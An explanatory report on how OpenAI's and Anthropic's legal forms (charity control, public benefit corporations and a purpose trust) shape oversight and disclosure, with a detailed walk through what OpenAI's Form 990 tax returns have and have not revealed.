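# What nonprofit, charity and public-benefit-corporation reporting reveals about AI developers

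## The legal forms of OpenAI and Anthropic, and who oversees each

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are American artificial intelligence (AI) developers. Both sell their products for profit, but have also adopted legal forms that commit them to a public purpose. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of that company's board. Both businesses are also public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh interests besides their stockholders' returns.

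These legal forms generate records that most competitors do not have: charity tax returns, agreements with state attorneys general, statements to stockholders about the public benefit, and trust and charter documents with unusual clauses. How much an outsider can learn from each record depends on which legal form it comes from and who has a right to read it.

### Nonprofit, tax-exempt charity, public benefit corporation, purpose trust

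A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It can earn money and own a business, but it cannot distribute its profits to the people who run it. If its purpose is charitable, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, oversees its assets on the public's behalf and can go to court if the directors misuse them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, because it is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California.

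A corporation can be a nonprofit without having status under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. That status exempts a charity from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. In exchange, the charity must serve a charitable purpose, must not enrich insiders, and in most cases must file Form 990, an annual information return that anyone may read. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, grants the exemption and can revoke it.

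A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a company, not a charity. It has stockholders, pays tax like any other company and can list its shares on an exchange, but its directors have different duties. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public, lists three things that its directors must balance: the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit in its charter. A Delaware PBC must report on that benefit to its stockholders at least every two years. The stockholders oversee the PBC, and the law created no agency to check whether it does any good.

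In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, UC Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain why a company might want to be a public benefit corporation (PBC). In his view, even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to stockholders, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. A PBC's board could have weighed the other considerations too. Nobody has much experience of how this works at large companies, though. The listed PBCs that the Associated Press names, including the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

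The purpose trust, the least familiar of these forms, serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people, who can sue if the trustees cheat them. A purpose trust has no such people, and its trustees are constrained first by the trust's terms and by one another. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which quotes the company's description, Anthropic organised its trust as a purpose trust under Delaware common law.

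### OpenAI: from nonprofit to Foundation and Group

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is still to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for research and deployment, according to its *Our structure*. The subsidiary's "capped-profit" design limited investors' returns, and anything above the limit was to go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. It eventually invested more than $13 billion and, according to The Decoder, reportedly had a claim on about 49% of the profits.

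The cap became a problem once OpenAI wanted much more capital. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC in which the nonprofit would hold shares. The plan was controversial and drew legal challenges, including one from Musk, a co-founder. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reports that by May 2025 OpenAI had revised the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control and also become a large shareholder. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that his office had secured concessions on charitable assets and safety and would not oppose the plan in court.

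The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. The restructuring removed the cap, and all holders now own ordinary stock whose value rises and falls with the company's. At closing, the Foundation held 26%, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Ámbito, writing about the quarter to September 2026, describes Microsoft's share as still falling. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to further shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

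It is disputed whether a 26% stake fairly compensated the charity for what it gave up. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair stake would be more than half. OpenAI relies on the warrant in its response. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, adds that the charity's resources will grow as the company does.

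The Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group but controls it through special voting rights, which let it appoint every director and replace any of them at any time. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across the whole organisation, including the business.

On paper, the Foundation's power to dismiss the Group's directors is strong, but nearly everyone who would vote on a dismissal is also a Group director. At the restructuring, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter was also to sit on the Group's board. Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, attends the Group's board as a non-voting observer. OpenAI undertook to have a second director serve only on the Foundation's board within a year.

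### Anthropic: a PBC with a trust

Seven co-founders started Anthropic in 2021, and it has no parent charity. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) whose stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026. Two bodies outvote the public investors: a company owned by the co-founders, which holds 50.1% of the general vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trust elects three directors outright, as Boston 25 News explains, but can seat or remove a fourth only with the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) includes that fourth seat when it counts four of the seven directors as elected by the trust. The largest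 outside investors have no say in ordinary votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names Amazon and Google among the holders of non-voting stock, and The Tech Portal values each one's stake at more than $100 billion at the offer price.

| Class of stock | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
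| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| F (one share) | The co-founders' company | 50.1% on general matters, including directors outside the trust's seats | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors | None |

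### Developers that file none of this

Google and Meta develop advanced AI as conventional for-profit corporations. Neither is a PBC or controlled by a charity, and no purpose trust elects their directors. As listed companies (Google through its parent, Alphabet), they report their finances and business risks to the SEC. But they do not owe stockholders a statement on public benefit, there is no controlling charity's tax return for outsiders to read, and no attorney general has negotiated with them over a charity's stake in the business.

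Companies of this kind can still make promises. Google printed its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but the words had no legal force, as Boston 25 News points out. Google and Microsoft also publish regular updates on responsible AI and choose what to include.

Anthropic has both founder control and a public purpose, which are separate things. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through dual-class stock, in which some shares carry more votes than others. This arrangement is common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's Class F share is the same kind of arrangement. Its Class T share is unusual because the holder has no money at stake.

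Evidence like that on OpenAI and Anthropic is not available for much of the industry. An embarrassing line in OpenAI's tax return is not evidence that Google behaves better, because Google has no comparable return that the public can read.

### Who would know, and who could act

Transparency and accountability are different. Public disclosure means that anyone can read a document. Private disclosure means that only a regulator or a stockholder receives it. Enforcement is the power to make the company change what it does, whether by a court order, by removing directors or by stopping a product. A company can be subject to any one of these without the other two.

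On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for its listing to the SEC. The public version followed on 26 October, so for nearly five months the SEC had a draft that prospective investors could not see. The SEC's review was also not a judgement on the company's mission. The prospectus carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the securities nor vouched for the document's accuracy. The SEC is concerned with whether investors get honest information, and a PBC that openly neglected its public benefit could still meet that requirement.

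The trust has the opposite combination, a good deal of power and little disclosure. Theo Francis of the Wall Street Journal wrote in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), four days before the public filing, that the trust could fill the board and block important decisions under undisclosed terms. Earlier that month, a LessWrong post by loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), noted that the trust does not have to make public filings about its trust agreement.

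Now take a hypothetical case. A company's safety staff object to releasing a new model, and the board decides to release it anyway.

At OpenAI, the Group's directors would know of the decision, and so would the Foundation's, since they are mostly the same people. Kolter would probably know as an observer. His committee can halt a release, so it is the only body that could act before the model reached the public. The Foundation could replace the Group's directors afterwards. The attorneys general could go to court if they thought the charity's directors had broken the October 2025 agreements or neglected the charity's purpose, but they would first have to hear of the decision.

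The public would not find a disputed product release in any filing. A charity's tax return has no line for such releases, and it arrives late. The Foundation's return for 2025 made the news on 1 December 2026, eleven months after that year ended, in a New York Times report that Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reproduces.

At Anthropic, the directors elected by the trust would know, but it is less clear whether the trustees themselves would. In loops's reading, the charter before the listing required the company to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The examples loops gives do not include an ordinary product release.

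If the trustees did find out and disapproved, they could remove directors but not dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, because the trust can act only through board seats, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Gadinis adds that the trustees might not even be able to remove a majority of the board. The co-founders have enough votes to replace the directors outside the trust's seats, but the co-founders include the chief executive and the president, who might well have favoured the release. Public stockholders could sell their shares. Gadinis does expect them to learn more than they did when the company was private, partly because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust.

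At Google or Meta, the managers and directors would know. Apart from laws that apply to every developer, no trustee, charity or attorney general protecting a charity's assets would have a special right to be told, or the power to intervene on behalf of the company's stated mission.

In all of these companies, the people who made the decision are the most certain to know about it. Anyone else depends on a leak, a colleague willing to speak, or a record that surfaces later, so it helps to sort the evidence by the kind of record and how each record came to exist.

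An organisation writes its own tax return, though an officer signs it under penalty of perjury. OpenAI and the attorneys general negotiated their agreements, so the texts are good evidence of what the regulators thought worth demanding but poor evidence of what OpenAI has done since. A PBC's directors write the statement to stockholders, and Delaware law does not by default require them to publish it. Lawsuits can force further disclosure, because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages and its executives to testify under oath. Companies have the least influence over this material, but it covers only what the parties were disputing, and the opposing lawyers choose which pages the public sees.

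## What the charity tax return, Form 990, must disclose

Form 990 is the easiest of these records for an outsider to get. A 501(c)(3) charity must file one every year if its gross receipts reach $200,000 or its assets reach $500,000. The OpenAI Foundation files it as a public charity. Private foundations file Form 990-PF instead.

The form has twelve parts that every filer completes and a series of lettered schedules, most of which apply only to charities that answer "Yes" to a question in Part IV. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), some people rely on the return as their main or only source of information about a charity. Those readers would miss most of an AI developer's business, because a charity reports mainly on itself and generally cannot include the accounts of another organisation that has its own taxpayer number.

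The exceptions depend on the business's legal form. A charity that is the sole owner of a limited liability company usually reports the company's revenue, expenses and assets as its own, because tax law does not treat the company as a separate entity. If the business is a partnership, the charity reports its share of these amounts. If it is a taxable corporation, its accounts stay out of the charity's return. OpenAI Group is a corporation, so its sales and computing bills do not appear in the Foundation's statements of revenue and expenses, although the Foundation's shares in it belong on the balance sheet.

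### Mission and governance

In Part III, the charity states the mission its board has adopted, or writes "None" if it has not adopted one. Comparing returns from several years shows when the wording changed. The charity also describes its three largest programmes by spending and gives the expenses, grants and revenue for each. It should measure what it achieved, for example by the number of publications it issued. If the output is intangible, as in research, it describes the objective.

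Part III also covers significant new programmes and any that the charity changed or stopped. A charity that closed its AI safety research programme should report this if it ran the programme itself rather than through a subsidiary. The IRS no longer issues letters confirming a charity's exemption after such changes, so a new programme listed on a filed return does not mean that the agency has approved it.

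In Part VI, on governance, the charity reports how many voting directors it had and how many of them were independent. A director is not independent if the charity or a related organisation employed them, or paid them more than $10,000 as a contractor, not counting reasonable fees for board service. Certain transactions between either organisation and the director or a family member also count against independence. Owning shares in the business does not by itself, so a director with 1% of OpenAI Group, worth about $5 billion when the company's restructuring closed, could still be independent for this purpose.

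The charity must also report family and business relationships among its directors, officers and key employees. Two people who are directors of the same business have a business relationship under this rule, so most pairs of OpenAI Foundation directors have one. But the charity only has to write "business relationship", so readers learn very little from the disclosure.

In Part VI, the charity also states whether it has written policies on conflicts of interest and whistleblowers, and describes how it monitors conflicts. The IRS does not count competing duties to two organisations, such as those of a person on both boards, as a conflict unless the person has a material financial interest. Under this definition, the overlap between OpenAI's two boards is not a conflict in itself.

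Federal tax law does not generally require any of these policies, and a charity can lawfully answer "No". Some "Yes" answers also reveal little. In one IRS example, the preparer emails the finished return to every board member and nobody reads it. The charity may still answer that all its directors received a copy before filing, but it must describe its review process, or the lack of one, on Schedule O.

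A restructuring like OpenAI's would affect several lines of Form 990. The charity must summarise significant changes to its governing documents, including changes to its purposes or its directors' powers. It does not attach the new documents, but a corporation that changes its legal name must include the amendment. A charity that disposes of more than a quarter of its net assets must also complete Schedule N, even if it receives full value for them.

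Part VI has a separate question about the diversion of assets, meaning their unauthorised use, including theft. An authorised transfer to a for-profit subsidiary does not count if the charity receives a stake of fair market value in return. The charity itself judges whether the stake meets that standard when it fills in the form, so its answer would not necessarily reveal a dispute over whether 26% was enough.

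### Pay

Part VII lists every director and officer, paid or unpaid, with an estimate of the weekly hours they gave to the charity and to related organisations. It also lists key employees, broadly those with senior responsibilities and pay above $150,000, and up to five other employees who earned more than $100,000. Some former directors and staff must be listed too.

The charity must include pay from related organisations, which is useful for studying an AI developer. If one of the charity's directors draws a $2 million salary from the company the charity controls, that salary is in the table. Schedule J gives further detail on anyone whose total pay exceeds $150,000.

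The table lists only people with a position at the charity, so it leaves out a chief scientist whose only job is at the taxable subsidiary, whatever the salary. It also leaves out any rise in the value of shares that a director already owns, because that is not payment for services. A director could therefore be listed as earning nothing while holding a fortune in stock.

### Insiders, related companies and donors

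Schedule L covers dealings between the charity and its insiders: excess benefits, loans, grants and business transactions. An insider receives an excess benefit when the charity gives them more than it gets in return. The charity must report excess benefits, loans and grants of any size. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule L (Form 990)* (2023) set thresholds for business transactions. In general, the charity must report them if payments between it and the insider exceeded $100,000 in the year. It must also report a single transaction if the payments exceeded the greater of $10,000 or 1% of its revenue.

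For loans, grants and business transactions, the insiders are chiefly the people in the Part VII table, the charity's founders, its substantial donors and their families. A company also counts as an insider if these people together hold more than 35% of its votes. The IRS gives the example of a charity that pays $150,000 to a law firm where a director's child works. The charity must report the payments if the child is a partner with 36% of the profits, but not if the child is a first-year associate. Dealings with a publicly traded company in the ordinary course of the company's business are exempt if the charity gets terms at least as good as the public gets.

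The charity only has to make a reasonable effort to find out what it must report, and an annual questionnaire to its insiders is enough. If a donor proposes two people for a grant and assures the charity in writing that neither is the donor's relative or business associate, the charity has done what the IRS expects, even if the donor was lying.

Schedule R lists related organisations, including subsidiaries. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* explains that the charity must give each one's name, address, main activity, legal domicile and direct controlling entity. For a taxable corporation, the charity also reports its share of the company's total income and year-end assets, and its percentage ownership. These figures are the closest Form 990 comes to the subsidiary's accounts.

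Another part of Schedule R covers transactions between the charity and its related organisations. If the charity controls a company, it must report any interest, annuities, royalties or rent it receives from the company, and other types of transaction above $50,000 a year. Control of a corporation here means owning more than half of its stock, by votes or by value. The OpenAI Foundation has 26% of OpenAI Group's stock, so it could meet this test only through its votes.

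On Schedule B, a 501(c)(3) charity must still give the IRS the names and addresses of its larger donors, according to the IRS's *Forms, Schedules, and Instructions for U.S. Tax-Exempt Returns*, but a public charity may remove them from the copy it shows the public. The amounts and the descriptions of noncash gifts stay in unless they would clearly identify the donor. A reader may therefore learn that someone gave $10 million but not who it was. Schedule L similarly lists a person who is an insider only because of a donation as "substantial contributor", without a name.

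The IRS tells charities not to count donated services or the free use of equipment or facilities as contributions. If a technology company let an AI charity use its data centre for free, the charity would not report this as a contribution, although it could mention it in Part III.

Every filer must complete Schedule O, which contains the written explanations required elsewhere on the form. A charity may also use it to explain an answer more fully than required. It is often the best place to start when studying governance, because most of Part VI itself is numbers and ticked boxes.

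### A $20 billion contract with a director's firm

Suppose a charity controls a taxable corporation that develops AI. The corporation signs a $20 billion contract for computing hardware, and one of the charity's directors owns part of the supplier. Which Form 990 schedule would show this?

Schedule L's section on business transactions covers dealings between the charity and an insider. It does not cover this contract, because the buyer is the subsidiary, a separate taxpayer, and the charity is not a party. Schedule R does not cover it either, because the supplier is not related to the charity. If the charity lent its subsidiary money for the purchase, it would report the loan on Schedule R without naming the supplier.

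The contract might change one number in Part VI, the count of independent directors. A director stops counting as independent because of a transaction with a related organisation if that organisation would have had to report the transaction on its own Schedule L, had it been required to file one. In the IRS's example, the director sits on the boards of both the charity and the related organisation, as most of OpenAI's do. If such a director owned 40% of the supplier, the count would fall by one, but the form would not include a name, amount or reason. The count would not change if the director was also the company's chief executive, because a paid executive of a related organisation is already not independent.

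The result depends on who signs and how large the director's stake is. The table assumes that the supplier is privately held, has not donated to the charity and charges a fair price. It also assumes that payments have begun, that the director sits on both boards and is otherwise independent, and that no other insider owns shares in the supplier.

| Who signs the contract | Director's stake in the supplier | What Form 990 would show |
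|---|---|---|
| Taxable corporation that the charity controls | 20% | Nothing |
| Taxable corporation that the charity controls | 40% | One fewer independent director |
| Limited liability company that the tax system treats as part of the charity | 40% | The supplier's name and the year's payments, on Schedule L |
| The charity | 20% | Nothing on Schedule L |
| The charity | 40% | The supplier's name and the year's payments, on Schedule L |

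When a charity decides whether an insider received an excess benefit, it must count benefits provided by the entities it controls as well as those it provides itself. If its subsidiary overpaid a supplier in which the director held 40%, the overpayment could therefore belong on Schedule L, even if a fairly priced purchase would not.

The recipient would then owe a tax of 25% of the excess, and a further 200% if they did not correct the overpayment in time. Managers who knowingly and wilfully took part, without reasonable cause, would owe 10% of the excess, up to a combined $20,000 per transaction. On an overpayment of $1 billion, the recipient's 25% tax would be $250 million, while the managers together would owe at most $20,000. The charity would report this on its return only if it concluded that its subsidiary had overpaid.

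Form 990 has even less to do with the systems AI developers build. It has no line for model releases, safety test results, or incidents in which a system caused harm. The closest question is probably the one about diverted assets, which covers losses above $250,000 and often smaller ones. The theft of a model that the charity itself owned could belong there, but the theft of one owned by the taxable subsidiary would not.

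### Deadlines, public inspection and penalties

The return is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after the charity's year ends, which is 15 May for a calendar-year filer. Filing Form 8868 automatically extends the deadline by six months. For 2025 returns, the extended deadline fell on Sunday 15 November 2026, so charities had until Monday 16 November. A director's pay deal from January 2025 could therefore lawfully stay out of public view for more than 22 months. The New York Times reported on the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 return about two weeks after the extended deadline.

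Section 6104 of the tax code makes the return public. The charity must let anyone inspect it free of charge at its main office for three years. If someone asks for a copy in person, the charity normally provides it the same day. It has 30 days to fulfill a written request. It may charge reasonable copying and postage costs, and it need not supply individual copies if it posts the return online. The IRS also provides copies.

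The charity must also disclose its original application for tax exemption, the supporting papers and the IRS's letters about it. An AI charity's application may be worth requesting because it contains what the founders told the government they intended to do. The IRS withholds any trade secrets in it.

The penalties are small for a large charity. One with gross receipts above $1,309,500 pays $130 a day for a late return, up to $65,000. By comparison, the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. The IRS can impose the same penalty for an incomplete or incorrect return. A charity that files late can avoid the penalty if it has reasonable cause.

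If the charity ignores an IRS letter asking it to correct the return, the people responsible face a penalty of $10 a day, up to $6,500 in total. Refusing to let the public inspect a return costs $25 a day, up to $13,000, with another $5,000 if the refusal was wilful. A vague answer on Schedule O does not risk the more serious consequences. Wilful failure to file and fraudulent returns can lead to fines and imprisonment, and a charity that files nothing for three years in a row automatically loses its exemption.

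### What California adds

States can require charities to send them Form 990 as well, and each charity names those states in Part VI. Charities that operate or hold assets in California generally have to register with the attorney general's Registry of Charities and Fundraisers. They renew every year and include a copy of their federal return. The Registry posts filings online. A charity that falls behind can become delinquent, which bars it from operating or raising money in California until it fixes the problem.

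California also requires more financial information than the IRS does. A charity states on Form 990 whether an independent accountant audited its accounts, but only hospitals must attach the audited statements. California's Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004 requires a charity with gross revenue of $2 million or more, not counting government grants and contracts, to have its accounts audited and make the statements available to the public. Because the threshold is based on revenue, a charity with valuable shares but little income could fall below it.

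The audited statements are due within nine months of the end of the charity's year. For a calendar-year charity, that is 30 September, about six weeks before the extended deadline for Form 990. The statements may also contain more information about the business. Accounting standards often require a parent to combine its accounts with those of a company it controls, which Form 990 does not allow for a taxable corporation. Where the auditors apply that rule, the group's totals could include the subsidiary's revenue, costs and debts. The notes may describe large commitments and dealings with insiders, so a reader would be more likely to find the $20 billion contract there than on the tax return.

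## What OpenAI's tax returns have shown

OpenAI's charity has filed a return for every year since 2016. *Openai Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of charity filings, gives the figures up to 2024, and the New York Times reported on the 2025 return in December 2026. In those ten years the charity ran a research laboratory, then did very little, and then became the largest charity in the United States by assets.

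### From laboratory to small grantmaker

OpenAI applied to the IRS for tax exemption in 2016. It later gave the application to the Associated Press, whose story TRT World published as *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*. The founders planned to train an AI agent to play many different games, build a robot for housework and create technology that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language. They told the IRS that they did not plan any joint ventures with for-profit organisations or any role in developing commercial products. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that a charity's plans may change after it applies, but that it must report the changes on its annual returns, as OpenAI did.

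ProPublica's figures, in millions of dollars, cover the whole period before the restructuring:

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 2.7 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 10.5 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 25.9 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 | 31.0 |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 21.4 |
| 2021 | 0.003 | 1.4 | 20.0 |
| 2022 | 0.002 | 1.3 | 18.8 |
| 2023 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 22.7 |
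| 2024 | 0.004 | 7.8 | 14.7 |

Donors gave the charity about $97 million in its first three years, and it spent nearly all of the money. Salaries made up more than half of its spending in 2016 and 2017 but only about a quarter in 2018, when total spending rose by 80%. The exemption application listed a $10 million loan from Sam Altman, a founding director who is now chief executive. The charity had less than $93,000 in liabilities at the end of 2016, so by then it no longer owed him that money.

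When research moved to the subsidiary in 2019, the charity's spending fell by 94%. Donors still gave $33.6 million that year, more than in 2017, and the charity drew on its reserves for several years afterwards. For 2019 the charity reported minus $1.3 million in salaries for staff other than executives. A likely explanation is that the subsidiary had to reimburse the charity for certain research expenses, a duty described in the California copy of OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020.

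In 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, its charity had revenue of $44,485. OpenAI would have looked like a minor organisation with some savings to anyone who judged its size by the charity's accounts.

In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, OpenAI's charity lists the Sora video model, free access to the o1-mini reasoning model and a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory among its achievements. The charity credits itself with these because it controls OpenAI's business. But the programme's reported cost of $7.7 million is almost all grants to other organisations and doesn't include the cost of building the models.

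Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, argues in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) that people focus on whether OpenAI's wealth goes to charitable ends, but that it matters just as much whether its product serves humanity as the founders envisioned. Tax returns have no good place to report the latter, which limits their use in judging OpenAI.

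The grants are easy to check because OpenAI must name its U.S. recipients. In 2024 it made 14 grants for research on "superalignment", or how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. These came to $4.9 million out of $7.6 million in grants, including $950,000 each to Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. With another $1 million for an AI safety fund and $333,333 for the Center for AI Safety, safety and alignment received 82% of the total.

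### Pay

In its early years the charity employed the researchers directly. ProPublica lists $1.9 million for Ilya Sutskever, the research director, in 2016, about a sixth of the charity's spending that year. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, earned $384,167 there in 2018. In 2019 the same researchers began to be listed with two employers. John Schulman, for example, received $216,667 from the charity and $250,265 from related organisations. By 2022 the pay table included only one member of the technical staff.

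In 2024 the charity paid only one person in the table, its treasurer and secretary, who received $12,933. Its subsidiaries paid everyone else. Altman received $65,638, plus $48,036 in other compensation. The eight outside directors received about $971,000 in total, for an estimated five hours a week each. The amounts ranged from $53,494 for Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, to $143,702 for Lawrence Summers. The three people on the board at the end of 2023 received nothing that year.

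OpenAI reported eight of its nine directors as independent, although the business they supervised had paid all eight. This is consistent with the IRS definition, which disregards reasonable fees for board service. Part VI gives the count of independent directors but not their fees, which are in the pay table on the next page.

The pay table is least informative about shares in the business. According to Schedule J, three of the people listed in 2024 took part in a scheme granting "profits interests" in a related organisation. A profits interest gives its holder a share of growth after the grant date. If the company had closed and distributed its assets on the grant date, the holder would have received nothing, so OpenAI valued the interests at $0 as of that date. Charities are asked to list the people and the amounts on the form, but OpenAI's explanation includes neither names nor any later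 value.

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 covers the board's dismissal of Altman that November and his return days later. Schedule O gives the dates when people joined and left, but not the reasons. It lists Altman as chief executive until 19 November, although the board announced his removal on 17 November, and it omits Mira Murati, who was interim chief executive for the two days between. The return lists her successor, Emmett Shear, who held the job for ten days, with pay of $3,720. Altman signed the return on 13 November 2024.

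### Insiders and subsidiaries

ProPublica flags transactions involving conflicts of interest in the 2016 and 2017 returns, but not in later ones. For 2023 and 2024, OpenAI answered "No" to every question that would have required it to file Schedule L, which covers such transactions. These answers offer limited reassurance, because by 2024 the charity did little except make grants. Any large deal would have been with the business, and dealings of that kind became public only through lawsuits.

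OpenAI also answered "No" in 2024 when asked whether any of its directors had a business relationship with one another. The restructuring put most of them on OpenAI Group's board together, so the correct answer for 2025 should be "Yes".

Two answers in OpenAI's 2024 return appear to conflict. The IRS asks charities in joint ventures with taxable companies whether they followed a written policy for evaluating the ventures and protecting their own exempt status. OpenAI ticked "Yes", but explained in Schedule O that it had no written joint venture policy with its for-profit subsidiaries. It described other safeguards, including its control of the subsidiaries and clauses in their governing documents that put its exempt purposes ahead of maximising profits for other participants.

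Schedule R for 2024 lists 13 related entities, from the management company OpenAI GP LLC to subsidiaries in Ireland, Japan and Singapore. The columns for income, year-end assets and percentage ownership are blank. OpenAI explained that the charity had "a small investment interest" in the capped-profit companies and a right to all profits above the cap, and that its share of income and losses for the year was nil. Even basic facts need checking, because OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2021 gives Delaware as the legal domicile of the subsidiary OpenAI LLC, while the 2024 return gives California for the same company, with the same taxpayer number.

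The charity's balance sheet showed no value for its right to profits above the cap. At the end of 2024, the charity reported $14.7 million in assets, nearly all of it cash, and no investments. A few months earlier, investors had valued the business it controlled at $157 billion.

The charity's financial statements for 2024 were also not audited. OpenAI reported that an accountant had only compiled or reviewed them. For 2023, an independent audit of OpenAI's consolidated accounts had covered the charity. The charity's revenue of $691,271 was well below the $2 million at which California requires an audit.

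### The mission line

In its application for tax exemption, OpenAI gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit "humanity as a whole", with no need to earn a financial return. The mission statement in its *Form 990* for 2016 opens the same way, and its *Form 990* for 2017 repeats both points. The words "as a whole" were still in the return for 2019. OpenAI dropped them in its return for 2020, where it also wrote that it wanted to help the world build safe AI technology.

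By its 2023 tax filing, OpenAI was describing its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", still unconstrained by a need for financial return. It added that it aimed to deploy safe AI responsibly and distribute the benefits as widely and evenly as possible.

In its 2024 return, OpenAI cut its mission statement to one sentence: its mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". It removed the word "safely" and the references to freedom from financial return, responsible deployment and the even distribution of benefits. Altman signed the return on 17 November 2025, the last day of the extended deadline and 20 days after the restructuring closed.

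The change to the mission line does not by itself alter what the charity must legally do. A Delaware corporation's purposes are in its certificate of incorporation, and the corporation has to file an amendment with the state to change them. In a dispute about whether the directors had abandoned the charity's purpose, a court would start with the certificate. The mission line is a short description that the charity writes for the IRS, useful mainly as evidence of how its leaders chose to describe the charity. In the 2024 return, OpenAI reported a change to its governing documents, but the only change it described was to its name. The California memorandum, which OpenAI had signed three weeks earlier, has its own clause on the mission and binds OpenAI in a way that the wording of a tax form does not.

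To a critic, the timing suggests that OpenAI changed its mission statement to match what it had already become. OpenAI removed the limit on investors' returns in October 2025. In November it filed a tax return whose mission statement left out the promise to put humanity ahead of financial return and the word "safely". Musk had already accused the company's leaders in court of betraying the mission for profit.

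OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press in 2024, a year before Altman signed this return, that the organisation's missions and goals had remained constant while its way of pursuing them had evolved with the technology. The documents offer some support for this. OpenAI had already used the short sentence's formula in its 2018 charter, a public statement of its principles. The original goal did not include "safely" either, and the word appeared in the mission line only after the 2020 return. The programme description for 2024 still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity", and 82% of that year's grant money went to safety and alignment.

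The missing word is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI cares less about safety. The missing clause about financial return is more informative because it matches a change in the company's structure. Before October 2025, the charity was entitled to all returns above the investors' cap, but now it owns ordinary stock alongside them.

People who never open the return also see the line. Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, gives the short version as OpenAI's mission on its page *Openai Inc*, above a "Proceed with Caution" notice about California's investigation of the restructuring.

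### The 2025 return and the 2026 pledges

The first return to cover the restructuring became public around 1 December 2026, 13 months after the deal closed. According to a New York Times report shared on Slashdot, the Foundation held interests in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. It had started the year with about $14 million, so its reported wealth rose more than 11,000-fold, although it controlled the same business all year.

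Much of this was already known. OpenAI had valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, and the return added a year-end value of $140.2 billion. If the Foundation still held 26% at that point, this implies the whole company was worth about $539 billion, up from $500 billion two months earlier.

The $26.8 billion, which is 16% of the total, is less certain. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the filing, describes the rights as warrants. The warrant OpenAI announced requires a more than tenfold rise in the share price, so its present value depends heavily on assumptions about how far the price might move, and it could end up worth nothing.

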